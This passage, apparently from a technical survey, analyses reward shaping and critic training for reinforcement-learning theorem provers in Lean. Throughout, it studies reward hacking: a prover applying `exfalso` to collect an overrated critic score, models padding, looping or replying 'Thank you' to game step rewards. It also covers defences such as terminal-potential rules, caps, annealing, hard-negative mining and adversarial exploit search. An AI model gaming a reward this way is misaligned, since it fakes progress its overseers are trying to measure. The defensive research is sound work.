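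*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Other shaping rewards may still be harmless in a prover, but the designer needs a separate argument that they are safe.

### The end of an attempt

The potential has to be zero at the end of every attempt, whatever the critic's score for the last state. Suppose an attempt applies `exfalso` and stops, with γ = 1. If the code leaves the final potential at 0.80, then S is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, the same gain as in the table. If it sets the final potential to zero, S is 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. Any other failed attempt from the same starting state also gets −0.30, so `exfalso` no longer has an advantage.

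According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the rule is needed because each transition removes the potential that the previous one added, but the last state has no next transition, so its potential stays in the total.

Time limits need the same treatment. The original theorem covers tasks that go on forever or end in a fixed final state, but real training cuts attempts off. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) identifies the resulting bias as the γᵀΦ(s_T) term above and notes that it depends on the policy, because the policy influences where the attempt ends. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), setting the potential to zero at the step where an attempt actually ends fixes this, even if that step differs between attempts.

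The rule therefore applies when the prover gives up, hits an error that ends the attempt, reaches its tactic limit or times out. Omitting any of these endings creates an exploit. If the code applies the rule when the prover gives up but not when it times out, the prover can apply `exfalso`, wait for the timeout and keep 0.50.

Finished proofs are a partial exception. If γ = 1 and they keep a potential of exactly 1, the reward for each one rises by w. This makes proofs more valuable but doesn't change which policy finds the most proofs.

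### Why the guarantee can make shaping useless

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, in a task where only the goal brings reward, setting the final potential to zero gives all attempts that miss the goal the same return. The paper therefore uses a form of shaping that does not set the final potential to zero. A prover's designer faces the same choice, because potential-based shaping cannot both give different totals to failed attempts that end in different places and guarantee that the critic won't change the optimal policy.

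A common way to train language models is to sample several attempts at the same problem, add up each attempt's rewards into a single total and reinforce the attempts that beat the group's average. With undiscounted potential-based shaping, each total is R − wΦ(s₀). All the attempts start from the same theorem, so wΦ(s₀) cancels when the code subtracts the average, and training proceeds exactly as if there were no critic. If shaping does no harm in such a run, that is no evidence that the critic is safe.

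Shaping doesn't change the average direction of learning even when each tactic is credited with only the reward that comes after it. With γ = 1, the reward from state s_t onwards is R − wΦ(s_t). Φ(s_t) was fixed before the prover chose its next tactic, so subtracting wΦ(s_t) doesn't favour any tactic on average. An accurate critic can make the updates less noisy, because the difference then measures whether the attempt did better than expected.

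Shaping has its largest effect on algorithms that learn from the next reward plus an estimate of all later rewards. These algorithms use the critic's information immediately, without waiting for a finished proof. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose estimates start equal to the potential. Bahrpeyma adds that the proof is for tables of values and shouldn't be assumed to hold for neural networks. The result still suggests a simple alternative to using a shaping reward: initializing the prover's value estimate from the critic.

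The theorem gives the prover the least protection under these same algorithms, because it compares policies by their exact expected reward, while training has only estimates. When a prover uses `exfalso`, it receives 0.50 at once and loses 0.80 at the end of the attempt. If its estimate of future reward starts near zero, `exfalso` looks like a net gain until the estimate includes the later deduction. Every failed attempt provides data about that deduction, so training should usually correct the mistake, but this may take a long time if the network estimates values poorly in unfamiliar states. Until then, the policy visits more `exfalso` states and fewer useful ones.

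The reward also does not discourage `exfalso` on theorems the prover never solves, because every attempt on them earns −wΦ(s₀), whether or not it uses the exploit.

### Potentials that change during training

A critic may receive updates while the prover trains, so the value of a state can change between the prover's arrival and its departure. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the guarantee survives if each state keeps the potential it had when the learner reached it:

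**F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)**

Here t and t' are the times of arrival at the two states. The intermediate terms cancel as before, and the total is the reward for proofs minus Φ(s₀, t₀). The potential doesn't have to stabilize. To demonstrate this, Devlin and Kudenko included agents whose potential was random and never stabilized.

The simplest implementation scores each state once, on arrival, then adds that score to the reward and subtracts the same score on departure. Suppose the prover reaches b + a = c when its value is 0.45, and an update then lowers the value to 0.35. If the code looks up the value again at departure, it adds 0.45 but subtracts only 0.35, which gives the prover 0.10 of extra reward that has nothing to do with the proof.

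Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of rescoring stored proof attempts. If the state before each step keeps its old value while a newer critic scores the state after it, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Scoring both states with the same version of the critic preserves the cancellation, although the prover then trains on a slightly different reward after each critic update.

Bahrpeyma also warns against claiming that the guarantee holds for the original task when the potential depends on the learner's own values, stored data or current policy. A critic trained on the prover's latest outcomes has this kind of dependence. A reasonable precaution is to freeze the critic while the prover collects and learns from a batch of attempts, so that the fixed-potential theorem applies directly within each batch, and to update the critic between batches.

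### How much success a shaping reward can cost

Some useful shaping rewards are not differences in potential. A designer might want to reward a prover for stating a lemma it later uses, or give more credit to failed attempts that got further. Such a reward may be convertible into potential form, but the conversion needs checking. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends potential-based shaping to bonuses that depend on an arbitrary set of variables. However, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that later work showed a conversion method published in 2015 could alter the optimal policy.

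Without a potential, the designer can still limit the damage by limiting the total. Let P be a policy's probability of finishing a proof, and suppose that S for a whole attempt always lies in a range of width B. Call the policy with the highest P the best prover, and the policy with the highest expected R + wS the trained prover. The trained prover's total reward is at least as high as the best prover's:

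P(trained) + w·E[S, trained] ≥ P(best) + w·E[S, best]

Here E[S, trained] is the trained prover's average shaping reward. Moving terms gives

**P(best) − P(trained) ≤ w(E[S, trained] − E[S, best]) ≤ wB**

The last step holds because two averages of values from a range of width B cannot differ by more than B. Again, the bound holds however wrong the critic is. If training stops at a total reward up to ε below the maximum, the loss is at most wB + ε.

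With w = 0.1 and B = 1, the loss is at most ten percentage points. The earlier `exfalso` example is within this limit, because at w = 0.1 the exploit beat honest work only on theorems with a success rate below about 5%.

A limit of ten points does not protect theorems the prover solves 2% of the time, because their success rate can drop to zero without violating it. Guaranteeing that the prover keeps at least half of that rate would require wB to be at most 0.01, which leaves little room for guidance. The overall success rate is not a good safeguard either, because if a tenth of the training theorems have a 2% success rate, losing all of those proofs lowers the average by only 0.2 points.

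The bound also fails if the training code rescales rewards. Suppose eight attempts at a hard theorem all fail, seven with S = 0.30 and one, which used `exfalso`, with S = 0.80. If the code subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the `exfalso` attempt gets a score of about 2.6. It gets the same score at w = 0.5 and w = 0.001, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. So on theorems the prover never solves, where only shaping makes rewards differ, lowering w doesn't weaken the effect of shaping. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this.

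### Caps on steps and on whole attempts

A designer can fix B by capping the shaping reward for each step or for the whole attempt. A cap on each step limits the effect of one badly overrated state, but the total still grows with length. If each tactic can earn between 0 and 0.01, an attempt of 200 tactics can earn 2, and the possible loss at w = 0.1 is 20 percentage points. Lowering B to 1 at that length requires a cap of 0.005 per tactic. A five-tactic proof could then earn at most 0.025 in shaping reward, which at w = 0.1 adds 0.0025 to its reward of 1.

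An episode cap limits the total shaping reward in an episode of any length. For example, the code can stop giving shaping reward once the total reaches 1. If it rewards only increases in critic value, the rewrite loop reaches this cap in seven round trips, and further looping adds nothing. By then the prover has wasted up to fourteen tactics, and any real progress it makes afterwards earns no shaping reward. Adding a modest cap on each step slows this down, because the prover can't use up the episode's total on one or two bad states.

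Capping signed changes can again let the prover earn reward by going in circles. Suppose the limit is 0.10 in either direction, and the prover finds a route that climbs from 0.30 to 0.45 in two steps of 0.075 and returns in one step. It gains 0.15 on the way up but loses only 0.10 on the way down, for a net gain of 0.05 per loop. The cap should instead apply to the critic value before the code computes any differences. A critic value capped at 0.50, for example, is still a potential, so its changes still cancel over a loop.

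### Process rewards in informal mathematics

Three studies of process reward models tested ways to keep language models from exploiting step scores. All three used natural-language mathematics with answers a program could check, so they are indirect evidence about Lean provers.

After the failure with raw step scores, Gao, Xu and colleagues tested two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

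**clipped reward = min(r − η, 0)**

With Clip, most steps earn nothing and poor steps are penalized, so extra steps cannot raise the total reward. But Clip sets no lower limit, so B still grows with the number of steps. In a prover, Clip could also reward giving up early, because a shorter attempt has fewer steps that can be penalized.

Delta sets each step's reward to its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets zero. The rewards for a whole solution therefore add up to the first step's score, however many steps it has.

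Delta subtracts in the reverse order from potential-based shaping, so the payment for a step depends on the next step, which the model hasn't written yet. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step only with payments from that point on. Gao, Xu and colleagues show that these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer, so each step still gains from being overrated. Delta would stop a prover from profiting by adding tactics, but an `exfalso` with at least one tactic after it would still get credit for its score of 0.80.

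The results on MATH for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

| Reward in training | Most probable answer | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus raw step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

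Both corrections stopped the collapse, but they improved much less on rewarding correct answers alone, by at most 0.9 percentage points for the model's most probable answer and 1.4 for random sampling. Step scores had a weight of 1 and a correct answer had a weight of 5, equivalent to w = 0.2 in the notation used here. Standardizing the step scores instead gave 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. On solutions artificially padded with repeated steps, neither a length penalty nor length normalization reliably kept the padded version from scoring higher than the original.

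*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a later survey, still lists Clip and Delta among the ways to prevent repetition and padding.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the value of a solution depend on its worst step. If the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the solution is worth 0.2. The first two steps share responsibility for that result, and the third gets zero. In practice, lower scores get larger weights, so the minimum gets nearly all the weight. The total then stays within the range of a single score, and adding steps can't increase B.

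With the ordinary sum, training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average over five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to around 30. With the minimum, the average reached 49.3 using step scores alone, against 48.3 using checked answers alone. The best result, 53.3, came from using step scores on every problem and checked answers on a tenth of them. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later decline.

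When step scores were the only reward, the scores were rising by update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run of this type. The models had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing. A very short reply has no step that the reward model scores low, so its minimum step score is high. A prover could do much the same by playing `exfalso` and stopping, because the minimum over one state rated 0.80 is 0.80. Using the minimum protects against loops and padding, but a one-tactic attempt can still exploit an overrated state.

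Checked answers on a tenth of the problems were enough to keep the main run stable. This is encouraging for provers, since the kernel can check every theorem. But the weight on the step scores still mattered. In a separate run that combined both kinds of reward but doubled the step scores, training collapsed at update 365. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker had accepted as correct. The kernel would be harder to exploit in this way.

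### Rewarding progress under another policy

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a process reward should measure how much a step changes the chance of success, not the chance of success after it. Otherwise, a poor step from a promising state can score higher than a good step from a difficult one. For example, a step that lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55 would score higher than one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.40.

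The method estimates these chances with a separate policy that tries to complete the solution, called the "prover" in the paper and the "helper" here to avoid confusion. Each step's credit is the model's own chance of success after the step, plus a multiple of the change in the helper's chance.

The choice of helper makes a large difference. If the helper is the same as the model in training, the extra reward adds nothing to the policy update, because reinforcement learning already computes that update from the final outcomes. A very strong helper can recover from almost any step, so it doesn't distinguish good steps from useless ones. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a model with a strong helper's raw chance of success, the model learned only to rephrase the question.

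One way to build a helper is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt works. If one attempt from a state succeeds with probability q, the helper succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. For two states with q = 0.05 and q = 0.15, the helper's success probabilities differ by 0.10 with one attempt, 0.29 with four, and less than 0.01 with a hundred. For a Lean prover, this suggests choosing the critic's search budget so that search succeeds from some states and fails from others, since a very large budget could make the labels more accurate but less useful for telling states apart.

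In reinforcement learning with 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, the progress reward improved accuracy by more than 7% over a reward for final answers alone, and matched that reward's accuracy with about one sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter helper worked best for both models. The models in training soon surpassed it, but a fixed progress estimator based on it continued to help.

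This gain is much larger than those from Clip and Delta, but it doesn't come with the guarantee for potential-based shaping. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with only its own change, so the reward can alter what the model learns. If the updates also credited each step with all later changes, those changes would cancel. Crediting each step separately also means that the wB limit applies per step, where B is now the range of scores available at that step. At every step, the policy can trade up to wB in its chance of success for a better score, and over T steps the losses can add up to T × wB. With w = 0.1 and B = 1, that total reaches 1 after ten steps, so the limit no longer rules out any loss.

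The method's safety therefore depends on how accurate its estimates are. If the chance of success were estimated from real proof attempts, it would fall from 0.30 to zero after `exfalso` and the move would lose reward, but a learned estimate that rises to 0.80 would reinforce the move.

### Annealing

Annealing means reducing the shaping weight w during training, usually to zero. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes gradually reducing it to zero as an alternative way to preserve the optimal policy. This works because the wB limit on how much success the policy with the highest total reward can give up shrinks as w falls. At w = 0, only proofs are rewarded.

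A fixed schedule is easy to run. For example, w could fall linearly from 0.1 to zero over 10,000 updates. With B = 1, the limit on lost success would be five percentage points halfway through and zero at the end. But the designer has to guess in advance when the prover will be able to learn without the shaping reward.

Withdrawing help too early can stop learning on hard theorems. If each update uses eight attempts per theorem, then at a success rate of 0.1% only 0.8% of these groups of eight contain a proof, and without shaping the rest give the prover nothing to learn from. At a success rate of 5%, about a third of the groups contain one. If shaping is slowly raising success from 0.1% to 5%, removing it near the start wastes most of the training done so far, while removing it at 5% lets proofs take over as the source of reward. The shaping weight should therefore fall sooner for easy theorems,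 which need less help, and later for hard ones as long as their value gap is stable.

Tying the shaping weight w to the value gap bases it on evidence about the critic instead of a fixed schedule. With 400 independent states per checkpoint, one possible rule keeps w at 0.1 until the gap has risen by more than the earlier noise threshold of 0.07 relative to a control run without shaping. The rule then lowers w linearly, reaching zero at a rise of 0.17, so a rise of 0.12 would halve the weight to 0.05. Hard theorems need their own weight, based on their own gap.

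The rule shouldn't raise the weight w again just because the gap has narrowed. Reducing w may have narrowed the gap by removing the incentive for an exploit, and restoring w would bring the incentive back. It makes more sense to keep the lower weight until someone has repaired the critic.

If the shaping weight is always the lower of the two schedules' weights, the fixed schedule ensures that shaping eventually ends even if the gap measurement misses an exploit, and the gap rule can end it sooner. The gap rule's thresholds would need testing, however, because Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between how quickly a shaping reward changes and training stability as unresolved.

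Neither schedule removes habits the prover has already learned. If the prover applies `exfalso` in every attempt at a hard theorem, all those attempts earn zero once the shaping weight w reaches zero. Equal rewards don't push the policy to change, so it may keep applying `exfalso` indefinitely. The weight therefore has to fall while some attempts still succeed without the exploit.

The time between gap measurements therefore matters as much as the thresholds. In the run with doubled step scores, Cheng and colleagues saw the first abnormal solutions at update 361 and the collapse at update 365. A gap check every 50 updates would probably have missed those four updates, so the starting weight has to be low enough to tolerate for the whole interval between checks.

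## Training the critic on hard negatives from failed searches

Limits on the shaping reward do not change the critic, so it will still give the `exfalso` state a value of 0.80 the next time a prover reaches it. Correcting that value means training the critic on hard negatives, which are states it rates highly but its training data labels as failures.

Critics trained only on successful proofs, such as those of George and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, get no examples of failure. Wang and colleagues' value estimate barely changed how many theorems their search proved. The search solved 195 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a competition mathematics benchmark, with the estimate and 193 without it. Even a critic trained on failures may not distinguish dead ends from long proofs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out that a very negative value in AlphaProof can mean either.

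Failed searches contain many dead ends, but also states from which the prover could have finished the proof with more time, and most of the work is telling the two apart.

### The mining procedure

1. Collect the unsolved states from the search trees, and record the policy version, the critic value and the search budget spent on each state.
2. Rank the states by critic value and take the highest.
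3. Remove near-duplicates.
4. Retry the remaining states with a larger budget, for example ten times the original.
5. Try to refute the states that are still unsolved.
6. Give each state a training label and a weight.

Each state needs its own record of the search budget spent on it because a search usually stops when it finds a proof. A state on another branch may have had only one visit by then, so its failure to produce a proof is almost no evidence against it.

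The third step can start from a check in Kripner and Straka's prover, which discards a tactic if it leads back to an earlier goal. The check ignores the order and names of goals and differences in whitespace. In one representative run, it rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics. A miner could also ignore variable names, but it has to compare the hypotheses, because a single missing hypothesis can make a provable goal false.

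Consider what happens to the `exfalso` state. The critic value of 0.80 puts it near the top of the ranking. Every theorem about two arbitrary natural numbers with no hypotheses leads to the same state after `exfalso`, so the third step may reduce hundreds of copies to one. The longer search fails. The refutation then takes one line:

```
example : ¬ ∀ (a b : ℕ), False := fun h => h 0 0
```

This proof assumes that h proves `False` for all a and b, and applies h to 0 and 0 to get a contradiction. The kernel accepts the proof, so the state gets the label 0.

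A quick search for counterexamples before the long retry can save a lot of compute. *Generative Logic* (2025), which describes an automated reasoning engine, checks conjectures against small tables of known facts and removes most of the false ones before any proof search. Lean's Plausible library tests statements on sampled values. *SeQLean* (2026), a tool for checking whether database queries are equivalent, uses an adapted version and notes that Plausible reports a failure only with a proof that the property fails, so the miner can use such a report as a refutation. If the test finds no counterexample, the state goes on to the retry.

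### What a failed search shows

Searches often miss proofs that exist. Wang and colleagues' prover solved 188 of the 244 miniF2F problems with 512 simulations per search and 195 with 8,192. With the larger budget, it solved about an eighth of the 56 problems it had missed with the smaller one.

The results had almost stopped improving by then, with 194 problems solved at both 2,048 and 4,096 simulations. Kripner and Straka cite a score of 99.6% on the same benchmark, or 243 problems out of 244, for Seed-Prover, a stronger system. Unless the two evaluations used different versions of the problems, at least 48 of the 49 problems the weaker system failed to solve are provable. The proportion of provable states inside a failed search would be lower, since many of those states are dead ends.

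A small change to the prover can turn a failure into a proof. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), one run used up all 31 rounds on a problem without solving it, while a run that also kept a memory of its failed attempts solved it in round nine. *MathAdv* (2026), which compares failed and successful Lean proofs, finds that many failed proofs begin with a reasonable idea and then go wrong because of a missing step, an unsuitable tactic or a lemma that doesn't exist. The prover instructions in *h1* (2026) describe "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" as a fallacy.

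After the retry and the refutation attempt, each state has one of three results:

| Result | What it establishes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | No prover can finish the proof at any budget | 0 |
| Proved at the larger budget | A proof exists, but the original search missed it | Estimated success rate at the original budget |
| Unsolved at the larger budget | This policy failed with this budget | A low estimate, with a small weight |

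*Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) follows the same order when it checks software. If proof search fails, the system tries to prove the negation, and if that fails too, it passes the case to a human as undetermined. Hard-negative mining involves thousands of states, too many for human review, so the critic's training has to account for uncertainty about the undetermined ones.

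Suppose the miner collects 1,000 unsolved states with an average critic value of 0.80, and a retry at ten times the budget proves 120 of them. (These numbers are illustrative, as are any later ones not attributed to a named study.) Labelling all 1,000 as unprovable would have been wrong for at least those 120. We still don't know whether the other 880 are provable, so between 12% and 100% of the 1,000 are.

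More proof attempts can only raise the lower limit on the share of provable states, so lowering the upper limit requires refutations. If the miner refutes 310 of the 880, at most 690 of the 1,000 states are provable, and the range narrows to between 12% and 69%. The status of the other 570 remains unknown. Extrapolating from the 120 proved states would be risky, because the miniF2F results levelled off while dozens of provable theorems remained unproved.

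*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) warns that failure to find a counterexample is not evidence of truth. This is a good rule for deciding whether to rely on a theorem, but for a miner estimating probabilities, a failed refutation is some evidence. How much depends on the refuter's record on false statements of that type. Surviving the test is meaningful evidence for a statement about small numbers if the refuter catches nearly all false ones, but very weak evidence for a statement about continuous functions if the refuter almost never succeeds on those.

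The 120 states that the retry proved shouldn't be labeled 1 either. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* defines its critic as an estimate of the ability to find a proof, and the critic here likewise predicts success within a stated budget. The search had already failed once on all 120 states at the original budget. If the longer search is roughly equivalent to ten separate attempts, a state with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of being proved in the retry. Many of the 120 therefore probably deserve a value closer to 0.10 than to 0.80. The critic overrated them too, but labeling them 0 would make them indistinguishable from dead ends.

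### Turning a proof state into a statement to refute

In a proof state, the variables and hypotheses stand outside the goal. A refutation has to bring them together into one closed statement, meaning a statement that depends on nothing outside itself. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) gives the example of a theorem that assumes a = 4 and claims that a is prime. Its negation is:

```
¬ ∀ (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4), a.Prime
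```

In general, a state with variables x, hypotheses H and goal G becomes

**∀ x, H → G**

The refuter tries to prove the negation of this whole statement, which it can do by finding values of x that satisfy every hypothesis and make the goal false. The *h1* instructions specify the same form, with every parameter and hypothesis inside the negation.

Negating only the goal would be a serious bug. It would produce ∀ x, H → ¬G, which is trivially true when G is `False`. The miner would then count every state with the goal `False` as refuted, even one whose hypotheses include a < b and b < a. Those two hypotheses contradict each other, so `exfalso` was a good move and one more tactic can finish the proof. A critic trained on such labels would learn to reject proofs by contradiction in general.

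Some tactics leave a value undetermined. To prove a ≤ c, a prover can apply `Nat.le_trans`, which derives it from a ≤ m and m ≤ c for some number m between them. If the prover hasn't chosen the number yet, Lean writes it as `?m`, called a metavariable, and the prover has to close both a ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ c. The variable a stands for any number, but the prover is free to choose ?m. The closed statement therefore has to say that a suitable m exists:

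**∀ a c, H → ∃ m, (a ≤ m ∧ m ≤ c)**

Suppose the original goal was 5 ≤ 3, which is false. The new goals are 5 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 3. Choosing 5 proves the first and choosing 3 proves the second, but no number satisfies both. A critic that scores the goals separately could give each a value near 1, and a refuter that tests them separately would find nothing wrong. A refuter that reads ?m as "every m" instead of "some m" would make the opposite error. It would reject 5 ≤ ?m because the inequality doesn't hold for every m, even though the prover could close that goal by choosing 5. The correct refutation is a proof that no m satisfies both inequalities.

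For this reason, Kripner and Straka, like Wang and colleagues, keep goals that share a metavariable together during search, and the miner should treat them as one state. It also has to preserve the order in which variables appeared, because a value chosen before the prover introduces x can't depend on x. In the natural numbers, for example, changing the order turns the true statement "for every x, some m is at least as large" into the false statement "some m is at least as large as every x". If the code can't reconstruct the order reliably, it is safer to leave the state unrefuted.

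Refutations can also provide negatives that didn't come from a failed search. *Learning to Disprove* (2026), which trains language models to find formal counterexamples, creates practice problems by dropping a hypothesis from a theorem and negating what remains. If we drop b = 0 from the theorem that a − b = a if b = 0, the remaining goal is false when a and b are both 1. The states with and without the hypothesis are almost identical but should get very different values, so a critic that ignores hypotheses can't fit both.

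### Hard zeros, soft labels and rankings

The simplest choice is to label every unsolved state 0. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* also uses hard zeros in its ideal value function, but it assumes that no later tactic can repair the proof after an error. That assumption holds for a refuted state but not for one whose search timed out.

Soft labels allow for the possibility that a failed state has a proof. One standard estimate after k successes in n attempts is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives about 0.08 for no successes in ten attempts and 0.17 for one. A dead end that the refuter misses would then keep a value of about 0.08 after ten failed attempts. With a shaping weight of 0.1, it would add about 0.008 to the prover's reward, compared with 0.08 if the critic valued it at 0.80, a reduction of about nine tenths.

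A ranking avoids numerical labels altogether. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, chose this approach over training on whether each state could be proved. Their critic learns from pairs of states, with the loss

**−log σ(V(better) − V(worse))**

where V is the critic's score and σ turns the difference into a probability that the critic has the order right. In a path pair, both states come from a successful proof, and the one closer to the end is better. In a sibling pair, a state on the successful path is better than another state with the same parent that didn't lead to a proof. Wu and colleagues didn't require a refutation of the sibling. They reason that the prover could still get from the sibling to the successful state and finish from there, which makes the sibling at least as far from the end.

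That reasoning is wrong for `exfalso`, because later tactics can't restore the original goal, but the ranking is still correct. The more serious problem is that neither path pairs nor sibling pairs compare the `exfalso` state with the starting state. For a + b = b + a, a path pair ranks the finished proof above the starting state, and a sibling pair ranks it above the `exfalso` state. The critic can satisfy both rankings and still rate `exfalso` as progress. Theorems without a successful proof supply neither type of pair, and the exploit is most rewarding on those theorems.

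A later critic comes closer to making the missing comparison. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained a language model to repair complete Lean proofs using the compiler's error messages. Each state in their search is a failed proof with its errors, and the root of the search tree represents starting over. They trained their value model to rank the root above every state outside the successful repair paths. The equivalent rule for proof states would rank a + b = b + a above its `exfalso` state. But it would also rank the starting state above unsolved states where the prover had made real progress, so it shares the main weakness of hard zeros.

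Both critics improved search. On miniF2F with 256 passes, Wu and colleagues' prover solved 59.4% of the problems without the critic and 65.9% when half the passes used it. On the 660 problems of PutnamBench, Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter prover solved 104 with random search and 110 with the value model. Their 8-billion-parameter prover solved 21 and 25, respectively. These experiments compare search with and without a critic, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from training on failures.

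The LeanProgress ablations can't settle that question either, because the LeanProgress data contains no failures. They do show that the predictor is more accurate when it sees the tactics used so far (75.8%) than when it sees only the current state (62.5%). But a critic trained on hard negatives with this extra input could learn to give lower scores whenever `exfalso` appears in the proof history, and would then miss the same dead end when another tactic led to it.

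Ranking scores also aren't probabilities. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores must be converted to success rates before they can be used to measure the value gap. Wu and colleagues list the lack of a stable metric for their critic as a limitation.

Another option is to learn from positive and unlabelled data, which treats unsolved states as a mixture of provable and unprovable ones. If a share π of the mixture is provable, then

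**average over the mixture = π × average over provable states + (1 − π) × average over unprovable states**

Suppose the critic gives unsolved states an average value of 0.30 and known provable states an average of 0.70. If π, the fraction of unsolved states that are provable, is 0.20, the unprovable states must average (0.30 − 0.20 × 0.70) / 0.80 = 0.20. Training applies the same subtraction to the critic's loss to estimate its loss on unprovable states without knowing which ones they are.

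The estimate depends heavily on π. At π = 0.40, the unprovable states would average only 0.03, and in the earlier example π could be anything from 0.12 to 0.69. The method also usually assumes that the provable states hidden in the mixture resemble the known ones. Search tends to prove the easy states first, so the hidden ones are likely to be harder. The 120 states proved on the retry are a better model for them than the original successes, although they are probably still too easy.

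For a critic that outputs probabilities, the safest combination is probably hard zeros for refuted states and soft labels with small weights for the rest. Training on refuted states alone would bias the critic, because counterexamples are much easier to find for statements about small numbers than for abstract algebra. The critic might then learn to score arithmetic states too low.

Some critics use no training labels. *VERITAS* (2026) prompts a language model to estimate the chance of finishing the proof from each state, with an instruction to answer 0 if the goal is false or needs contradictory hypotheses. This instruction covers the `exfalso` case exactly, but the model still has to recognize the case, and refuted states would be a good test of whether it does.

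### Correcting for oversampling

Hard negatives may be a small part of the critic's data, so a designer may want to sample them more often. This makes the critic too pessimistic, because it learns the proportions of successes and failures in the data it sees. If negatives appear k times too often relative to successes, the true probability p and the critic's output q are related by

**p / (1 − p) = k × q / (1 − q)**

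The odds of success are p / (1 − p). With k = 4, an output of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1, so the corrected probability is 0.50. Without the correction, a well-trained critic would have a value gap of −0.30 on such states.

A single correction factor for all negatives is enough only if mining raised each one's chance of selection by the same ratio. Hard-negative mining selects by critic value, so a failed state rated 0.80 might be twenty times as likely to enter the data as one rated 0.30. Dividing each example's weight by how much the miner oversampled it corrects for this. A negative sampled four times as often as the prover meets such states gets a weight of one quarter. The total influence of these states then matches how often the prover meets them, but the critic learns from a greater variety of them.

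Removing duplicates needs a similar correction. If one copy of the `exfalso` state replaces 300, it should carry their combined weight, perhaps capped so that a single state doesn't dominate a training batch.

These distortions can be large. LeanProgress, for example, rebalanced its data by keeping 1% of the data from the shortest proofs and all of it from the longest. If a state is equally likely to come from either group in the rebalanced data, it is 100 times as likely to come from the short group as from the long one in the original data. A predictor trained on the rebalanced data will therefore tend to overestimate the remaining steps on the original mix. The rebalancing is reasonable if the aim is to learn about long proofs, but a prover's reward should not depend on it.

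### Rejecting difficult states that have proofs

Too much training on hard negatives can make the critic undervalue provable states. If most of the negatives have the goal `False`, the critic may learn to give every such state a low value, even when the hypotheses contradict each other and the goal is therefore provable. It may also learn to treat long goals or unfamiliar definitions as signs of failure, because the prover tends to run out of time on them. The value gap on the mined states would still look excellent, since a critic that gives every state a low value doesn't overrate dead ends.

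To detect this, the designer needs a control set of states that have kernel-checked proofs but resemble the hard negatives. It should include proofs by contradiction just after `exfalso`, early states from long proofs, and states that the prover finished only at the larger budget. The critic's training data must exclude every state from the theorems used in the control set.

Suppose training reduces the critic's average value for the hard negatives from 0.80 to 0.10. Before training, its average value for control states with a success rate of 0.50 was 0.55. If that average is now 0.48, the critic has learned to tell the two groups apart. If it is 0.15, the critic has mostly learned to give low values.

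A low value at the original budget may be accurate for states proved only at the larger budget, so a better test for these states is to pair each one with a refuted state and count how often the critic rates the provable state higher. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

An overly pessimistic critic can also keep its own mistakes from being found. In their last stage, Wu and colleagues used the critic to score all the unproved problems and searched only the top half. This saves a lot of compute, since 98.5% of their CPU time had gone to problems they never proved or disproved. But if the critic wrongly puts a provable problem in the bottom half, no search will find the proof that would correct it. Retrying a small random sample of low-rated states keeps some chance of finding these errors, and the new results can update the critic's labels.

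### Searching for exploits with an adversary

Failed searches reveal only the exploits that the prover has already found. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) deliberately searched for exploits in reward models for chat. They trained a separate language model to write responses that the target reward model scored above its average for ordinary responses but a second reward model scored very low. They added about 1,000 of these to the training data as rejected responses, each paired with a preferred ordinary response, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model in the same way, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

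The adversary found exploits far more often than ordinary policy training did. One test counted an attack as successful only if the target reward model scored the response above average while a trusted "gold" model put it near the bottom. The adversary succeeded on all test prompts, while a policy trained against the reward model for three times the optimal number of steps succeeded on 1.3%. Mining a prover's failed searches is more like ordinary policy training, so it may miss many exploits that a later prover could find.

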